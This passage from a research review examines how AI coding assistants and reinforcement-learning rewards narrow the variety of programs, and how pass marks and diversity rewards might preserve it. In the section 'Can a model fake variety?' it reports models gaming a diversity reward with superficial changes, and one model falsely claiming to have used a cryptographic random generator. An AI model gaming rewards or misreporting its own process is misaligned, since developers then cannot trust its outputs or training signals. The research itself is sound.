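TF-IDF responds mainly to surface style, and the embedding mainly to approach. In the real submissions, the average TF-IDF distance within a competition was about 0.78 when ChatGPT came out. It then fell by about 0.0017 a month, or roughly 0.07 over three and a half years. The trend in embedding distance did not change significantly.

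The second result does not rule out some narrowing of approach. The estimated change in the embedding trend was −0.0007 a month, and its 95% confidence interval includes a decline of 0.0021, which would be steeper than the estimated decline in TF-IDF distance. Burtch's other measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the submissions to a competition vary in. It gives stronger evidence that approach narrowed little, if at all, because the confidence interval for approach excludes all but a small decline. Surface variety clearly declined on the same measure.

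The code became more alike mostly in its routine parts. Variable names, library names and calls that load or plot data converged, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. The pattern also held among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT was released, so newcomers can't explain it.

Burtch also trained a classifier to recognise comments written by language models. Where the share of submissions with such comments was 10 percentage points higher, the average TF-IDF distance was 0.017 lower and the embedding distance was 0.009 lower. Both differences were statistically significant. Heavier use of AI may therefore be associated with slightly more similar approaches, even though the overall trend doesn't show this.

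### Do all models write in the same style?

Naming habits have also shifted outside competitions. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of Python function names in snake_case (lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `max_length`) rose from 40.7% to 49.8%. Language models use snake_case more than the human programmers in the study did, so the rise is consistent with the models' influence.

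This is only a correlation, however. Python's official style guide has long recommended snake_case, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the naming trends began before language models were widely used. They also found fewer clear trends in C and C++.

Each model has consistent coding habits that differ from those of other models. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) collected 32,000 C programs from eight models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Among five models from different companies, it identified the right one 95.40% of the time.

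Comments were the strongest clue to which model wrote the code. Removing them lowered one simpler classifier's accuracy on the five models from 92.65% to 85.45%. Measures of program structure added almost nothing to accuracy in the comparison of the two GPT models. Accuracy may be lower on new kinds of task, because all 4,000 tasks came from 300 templates and similar tasks probably appeared in both training and testing.

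*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a less successful attempt to tell ten model families and human authors apart, which is weak evidence that models write alike. The first classifier labelled almost everything as human, which was usually right because 88.4% of the training programs were human, but its F1 score averaged only 0.086 across the classes. Giving more weight to the rare classes raised the score to 0.345. Chauhan and Nur suggest that shared training data makes models' code similar, but the class imbalance explains much of the failure.

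Two models can therefore be easy to tell apart by their comments and still use the same algorithm. Human code can also become more uniform while models keep distinct styles, partly because many programmers may use the same few assistants and pick up their style.

### Who chooses the approach?

DivAlgo found much less variety of approach in models than in people, while the Kaggle study found no clear loss of variety among people who had access to models. Burtch offers an explanation that fits both findings. People's solutions converge on the model's defaults only in the choices they delegate to it. For example, a contestant may tell an assistant which machine-learning method to use but leave the seed, variable names and data loading to the model. In DivAlgo, the ordinary prompt contained only the problem, so the model chose the approach as well.

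The breakdown of the Kaggle code supports this account, since contestants would be most likely to specify calls to machine-learning algorithms in their prompts. But Burtch did not see the prompts, and other explanations are possible. Kaggle ranks contestants against each other, which rewards trying something different. Many contestants may also have used AI very little. The comment classifier flagged only about 17% of submissions by mid-2026, which Burtch treats as a lower bound. If the true share were 17%, both programs would be AI-assisted in only about 3% of pairs. Low use would make convergence harder to detect in both surface style and approach, but surface style did converge.

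If delegation is the cause, the range of approaches should narrow when a model is left to choose them. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had this choice. Each agent repeatedly edited the code that trains or prompts a small language model. The program kept each edit that improved a chosen metric and undid the rest. The agent's own weights did not change.

Over 500 rounds, the text of the accepted edits stayed as varied as before. But the researchers also grouped the edits by purpose, and the number of groups fell by 50% to 70%, so the agents were writing varied code for fewer ideas. On one task, the researchers sorted the edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the learning rate. The entropy of this mix fell from 1.76 to 1.18, equivalent to going from 5.8 equally common kinds to 3.3.

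Some concentration is natural as a search learns what works, but here it seems to have done harm. By round 300, the agents' average gains on the chosen metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times their gains on separate tests. When the researchers then steered the agents towards neglected kinds of edit and blocked near-repeats, the share of the gain that carried over to separate tests rose from 44% to 71%, with almost no loss on the chosen metric. This experiment followed successive edits to one program rather than independent answers to one prompt, so it supports Burtch's explanation only indirectly.

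If the explanation is right, a person can also restore variety by specifying the approach. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) tested this on three textbook tasks in *The Invisible Lottery*. When the prompt named an algorithm, three commercial models used it in 118 of 120 runs, counting different names for the same method as one. Every program passed its tests.

Specifying an approach worked less well on DivAlgo's competition problems. When the prompt described a human approach that the model seldom used, the share of solutions using it rose from 15.4% to 34.7%. When the prompt described the approach the model already preferred, 93.8% of solutions used it. So delegation is only part of the explanation. A programmer can easily get a familiar algorithm by naming it, but a model may fall back on its usual approach when the alternative is hard.

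### Small cues, different algorithms

A programmer can also unintentionally influence which algorithm a model uses. In their main experiment, Narula and colleagues kept the task the same and added a line of context to the prompt, such as a job title, a type of project or a team name. They ran 46,535 trials on 11 tasks with 15 model configurations and classified the algorithm in each program.

Prompt cues with a relevant meaning had large effects on the approach. When the prompt stressed readability, 89% of programs for visiting every node of a tree used recursion, in which a function calls itself, but none did when the prompt stressed memory. Recursion gives short, clear code, but a recursive program can crash on a very deep tree.

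Even irrelevant details, such as a team name or colour theme, seemed to affect which algorithm five commercial models chose. Changing these details shifted the share of runs using a given algorithm by 26 percentage points on average, though the median shift was zero. Some of the average shift is probably chance, because it compares the highest and lowest shares. Each model also had only about five runs per cue, so a single different result moves a share by 20 points.

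A task about Fibonacci numbers shows narrowing more clearly. The share of programs using a memory-saving version rose from 35% with no added line to 68–84% with an irrelevant identifier in the prompt. Irrelevant context may therefore make a model more likely to settle on one solution, although the researchers can't explain why.

The readability cue is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a quality score. When asked for all prime numbers below a limit, Claude used the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a fast method, in all five runs where the prompt stressed performance, and tested the numbers one by one in all five runs where it stressed readability. Every program passed. A preference for readable code can change the algorithm as well as the layout. A reward for readability might have the same effect, even on prompts that never mention it.

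### When programs fail together

A shared approach matters most when people rely on several programs to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a system runs two programs and fails only if both are wrong. If each fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of inputs.

The benefit shrinks if the same inputs are hard for every program. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programs that fail on input $x$. Two programs drawn at random both fail with probability

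$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the second is what shared difficulty adds. Suppose half of the programs fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs and none fail elsewhere. The average failure rate is still 1%, but two programs chosen at random both fail on 0.5% of inputs on average, which is half the failure rate of a single program.

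Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, measured this benefit for three old competition problems. They had 14 models write programs in four languages and compared these with human submissions from before language models existed. The table shows the ratio of a pair's reliability to a single program's, for groups of programs with the same average failure rate.

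| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Model programs often failed together, but so did human programs, and neither source was consistently worse. On a third problem, human pairs did better than model pairs at the lowest failure rates. Pairing a human program with a model program usually gave the best result, which suggests people and models tend to make different mistakes. The figures for very reliable programs are uncertain because they can depend on a single remaining type of fault.

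Coding agents show a similar pattern on a larger program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote the same missile-launch decision program. This time, agents built on different models wrote 48 versions in three languages. In a million random tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

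Even so, taking a majority vote among three versions reduced failures from an average of 387 for a single version to 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might prevent some failures that a wider choice of algorithms would not.

The Kaggle data may show shared failure outside such experiments. In competitions with more similar submissions, contestants' scores tended to fall further between the public test data and the hidden data that decided the result. Burtch could not separate the effects of similar approaches from those of similar wording because the two were too closely related. The comparison is also between different competitions, so differences in their tasks may explain the link.

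These drawbacks have to be weighed against the benefits of uniform code, which is easier for other programmers to read. For names and layout, the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks, because sharing variable names doesn't make two programs fail on the same input. A shared approach can also be worth having within one project, where a team can test it thoroughly and everyone knows how it works. The risk grows when many separate projects adopt the same approach, or when a developer samples several programs to check them against each other, because a flaw in the shared approach can affect all of them at once.

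## Can a quality score catch bad code and leave the choice of solution open?

A quality score narrows a model's style when it ranks correct programs by differences that are only a matter of taste. One way to prevent this is to replace the scale with a pass mark, so that every program above a minimum quality earns the full quality reward and every program below it earns none.

The four correct programs scored earlier under Robeyns and Aitchison's reward had weighted analyser findings $W$ of 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the pass mark allows a $W$ of up to 2, all four earn 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. Every reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the score no longer favours program A's type annotations. The table compares the advantages under three versions of the reward.

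| Program | $W$ | Graded score | Pass mark at $W \le 2$ | Pass mark at $W \le 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1.67 | 0 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.58 |
| C | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.58 |
| D | 2 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.73 |

The last column shows the risk of a stricter mark. Program D earns 0.5 and the others still earn 1.0, so training pushes against D harder than it did with the graded score. A pass mark rewards only crossing one boundary, so the developer has to place it where real faults begin. A limit on the total count does this crudely. A critical finding adds 10 to $W$, so a mark at 9 would reject any program with a critical security hole but accept one with nine missing docstrings. Separate limits for each severity would work better.

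A pass mark also removes any pressure to improve beyond it. If the mark allows up to two findings, a model whose programs always have two gets no extra reward for removing them. A stricter mark restores the pressure, but fewer programs then share the top score. Yao and colleagues' REAL framework sets the strictest mark, since its quality score allows no findings.

Pass marks suit static analysers better than LLM judges, whose scores are noisy. In Gerek and colleagues' study, generating a new rubric was enough to change a patch's score, so a patch near the pass mark could lose the whole quality reward. Yes-or-no criteria don't remove the problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these criteria atomic because the judge decides whether something is true, not to what degree. Each one is a small pass mark, but adding up twenty of them produces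 a graded score again.

### Counting quality only after the tests pass

Giving credit for quality only to working programs solves the separate problem of clean but broken code. In the earlier group of two correct and two failing programs, this condition raises the advantage of the correct program with two findings from −0.07 to +0.44 and lowers that of the clean failing program from +0.07 to −0.94.

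The condition does not change the pressure on style when every program passes. A developer can therefore combine it with a pass mark, so that any program that works and has no serious fault earns the full reward.

The condition also discards information on hard problems, because attempts that all fail earn the same reward. When Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent in *Before the Rollout Ends*, all eight attempts had the same test result in 43.8% of groups. Rubric scores still differed enough to train on 83% of these tied groups. But in some tied groups every attempt had passed, and there the extra signal could narrow the model's solutions.

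### Scoring faults and behaviour

A developer can also limit the criteria to faults and observable behaviour, as with the criterion that checked how the code handled quoted commas but left the choice of CSV library open.

*Before the Rollout Ends* puts this kind of restriction in a prompt. Its method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), scores an agent's unfinished run to predict whether the final patch will pass. The prompt for the rubric writer forbids standalone criteria about formatting, comments, cleanup or repeated code. These details count only if the visible change creates a concrete risk to behaviour, compatibility or maintenance. The prompt also prohibits rewarding a behaviour merely because most attempts share it. The second rule matters for variety because training already tends to make common solutions more common.

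The researchers used these rubrics to search for good patches on SWE-bench Verified. Every 20 steps, the agent tried eight continuations, and the search used the rubric scores to choose which ones to extend. With a budget of 60 steps, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 67.6% of issues, compared with 63.4% for the best rival method, which scored finished patches. Qwen 3.6 27B solved 71.4%, compared with 69.4%.

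These results don't show that the restrictions helped. The researchers removed five other parts of the system one at a time, including the comparison between attempts and the lessons from earlier tasks, but they never removed the restrictions. They also didn't measure whether the patches varied.

They then trained Qwen 3.5 9B with rubric scores as the only reward. It solved 51.6% of held-out issues, compared with 49.7% after training on test results and 44.5% before training. But the prompt for writing the training rubrics contains neither restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those rubrics after seeing earlier attempts and their test results, so the rubrics may favour the repairs that had already worked.

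Final code quality and maintainability carried only 0.47% of the weight across the 1,891 criteria that the researchers analysed, so style had almost no direct influence. However, some of the printed criteria still dictate the implementation. One scikit-learn criterion requires the patch to draw a single integer seed for each run and pass it to every serial call. Gerek and colleagues' experience suggests that telling the rubric writer to accept other methods won't always prevent such requirements.

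CER also treats ties differently in search and in training. In search, it writes extra criteria to separate tied attempts, which makes sense when it has to choose one. In training, the same step would create a preference between equally good solutions. The training version instead skips a group if its scores differ by less than 0.18 on the average criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences stay small. Both choices protect variety much as a pass mark does, although the researchers introduced the threshold to keep out noise from the judge.

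Restricting criteria to behaviour has a drawback too. Code with duplication and overlong functions can still work perfectly, so a score for behaviour alone would miss most of the verbosity and erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured. CER's exception for maintenance risks could bring such faults back into the score, but the judge would then decide by taste what counts as a risk.

### Rewarding different programs

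Even a quality score that favours no style leaves the narrowing that comes from training on tests. Le Bronnec and colleagues added a reward that opposes it directly. For a group of programs $Y$, the reward is

$$R(Y) = \sum_i c_i + \lambda \, \text{JDiv}(Y)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if program $i$ passes its tests and 0 if not, JDiv is the JPlag diversity of the group, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on variety. As in Pass@k training, each program's credit is the difference it makes to the group:

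$$A_i^{\text{div}} = \text{JDiv}(Y) - \text{JDiv}(Y \text{ without } i)$$

Suppose again that three programs filter a list and one loops over it, which gives a diversity of 0.16. Removing the loop would lower the diversity to 0, so the loop gets a credit of +0.16. Removing one of the filters would raise it to 0.213, so each filter gets −0.053. In a group of 32 programs with only one loop, the loop's credit would shrink to 0.02, which helps explain why the researchers tried weights as high as 6.

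On MBPP, a set of beginner exercises, Qwen3-8B reached a Pass@1 of 90.0% and a JPlag diversity of 0.927 with the variety reward. When trained for correctness only, it reached 79.1% and 0.305. The paper measures improvement from these figures rather than from the untrained model's, which is the fairer comparison because both trained models used the same tests. The table gives Pass@1 for all three models, first with correctness only and then with the variety reward.

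| Model | MBPP | Code-Contest | TACO-Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% → 93.2% | 16.8% → 17.8% | 24.0% → 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% → 90.0% | 17.4% → 20.3% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Olmo3-7B | 64.8% → 71.6% | 14.5% → 14.3% | 26.3% → 26.0% |

Diversity rose in all nine cases, but Pass@1 rose by a large amount only on the easy exercises. Over five runs of Qwen3-4B on TACO-Cobalt, Pass@1 averaged 26.5% with the variety reward and 25.2% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Pass@10 rose more clearly, from 40.8% to 46.7%. So on competition problems, the reward mostly helps a user who can sample several programs and test them.

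The test-based part of the reward is essential. When the researchers rewarded variety alone, diversity rose quickly and the programs stopped working.

### Should a wrong answer earn credit for being different?

Le Bronnec and colleagues add the quality and diversity rewards, so a broken program can still earn credit for diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* instead multiplies an answer's quality by its diversity, which is the share of the other answers that a classifier judges not equivalent to it.

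If this method, called Darling, treated the loop as different from the filters, the loop would earn 1 and each filter would earn 1/3. If the loop failed its tests, it would earn 0.

The researchers tested Darling on mathematics and open-ended prompts, not on code. On four sets of competition problems, greater variety didn't reduce accuracy on the first attempt. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged a Pass@1 of 26.9% after training with Darling, compared with 23.4% after GRPO, and a Pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%.

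Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, deliberately let some wrong answers earn credit. They score a whole set of $n$ answers:

$$f = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right) \times \frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

An LLM judge groups the answers by strategy. Four correct answers that share one strategy score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Replacing one of them with a wrong answer that tries a new strategy raises the score to 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375. Each answer's advantage depends on the scores of the sets that contain it, so training can make the failed attempt more likely. The researchers want this because a promising method may fail several times before the model learns to use it.

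In mathematics, the number of successful strategies per problem rose steadily under Poly-EPO, while under GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. The method's obvious drawback for code is that a developer who samples only one program doesn't benefit from a new approach that fails.

### Can a model fake variety?

A model can game a variety reward, just as it can game a quality score, because it can make its answers look different without changing the solution. This happened when the Darling researchers replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. In mathematics, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. Its Pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below ordinary GRPO's score.

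The classifier is harder to fool, but some of Darling's examples look padded. Asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the untrained Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 four times. The trained model answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, and claimed in three of the four answers to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, although it was only producing text. The researchers count different explanations of the same answer as meaningful variety. In code, the equivalent might be two identical programs with different comments.

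Their measure of variety on open-ended prompts isn't independent of the reward either, since the benchmark's classifier and the reward's classifier were trained on the same human labels. Pass@128 in mathematics is better evidence, because superficial differences between solutions don't produce correct answers.

Orney and colleagues told their judge to ignore tone, phrasing and writing style, but they acknowledge that a model might still exploit the judge. The same small judge supplied the training signal and counted the strategies. As a separate check, they compared the text of the answers and found that Poly-EPO's answers to a problem diverged earlier than GRPO's. This earlier divergence could come from a real change of strategy or just from a different opening sentence.

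In code, JPlag largely prevents a model from raising its variety score with the easiest tricks, such as renaming variables. Le Bronnec and colleagues also checked for padded answers, and found that full answers and extracted code stayed similar in length across training methods. Variety also rose among correct programs alone, from 0.275 to 0.921 for Qwen3-8B on MBPP, so broken programs don't explain the increase.

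These checks don't rule out contrived structure. When the researchers grouped near-duplicates, Qwen3-8B's correct programs were spread over the equivalent of 81 equally large groups per MBPP problem, up from 17. Few beginner exercises have 81 sensible implementations. One printed example, a recursive search for numbers that add up to a target, includes an unnecessary check for repeated values. Nobody ran a static analyser or asked programmers to read the code, so the variety reward may have brought back some of the clutter that quality scores are meant to remove.

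### Replaying different solutions

In *ELITEREPLAY*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) avoid this kind of gaming by leaving variety out of the reward. Before training, they prompt the starting model for many solutions to each problem, including ones that use approaches it rarely takes. They sort the correct solutions by approach and structure, and keep one of each kind in an archive. During training, 95% of the weight goes to ordinary GRPO and 5% to imitating solutions from the archive. The archive never changes, so the model can't increase its reward by producing superficial differences.

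They tested the method on writing database queries in SQL, using Qwen3.5-4B-Base. A query's strategy was its structure, such as joining two tables or using a nested query, so the results mostly concern implementation. These are the results on BIRD, a benchmark built from real databases, with 128 samples per question:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Different correct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
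| Archive, then GRPO without replay | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the archive | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

A model that saw varied solutions before GRPO lost them during training. Continuing to replay these solutions preserved them but lowered Pass@1 by about four points. On Spider, a second benchmark with other databases, replay did not lower Pass@1, and its score of 78.6% was the highest of the five training methods compared.

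The extra variety helped when a question had two valid readings. On a benchmark of such questions, 128 samples covered both readings 27.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% after ordinary GRPO. The untrained model still did better, at 37.0%.

A developer could also use the archive to apply a quality score without choosing the approach. When two correct queries are of the same kind, Moussa and colleagues keep the shorter one, but a short join never replaces a nested query. The developer could compare analyser findings instead of length, so a tidy hash-set program would replace an untidy one, while the best sorting program would keep its place. Nobody has tested this with a code-quality score. The method would also keep the slow duplicate finder with nested loops, unless the tests included a list long enough to rule it out.
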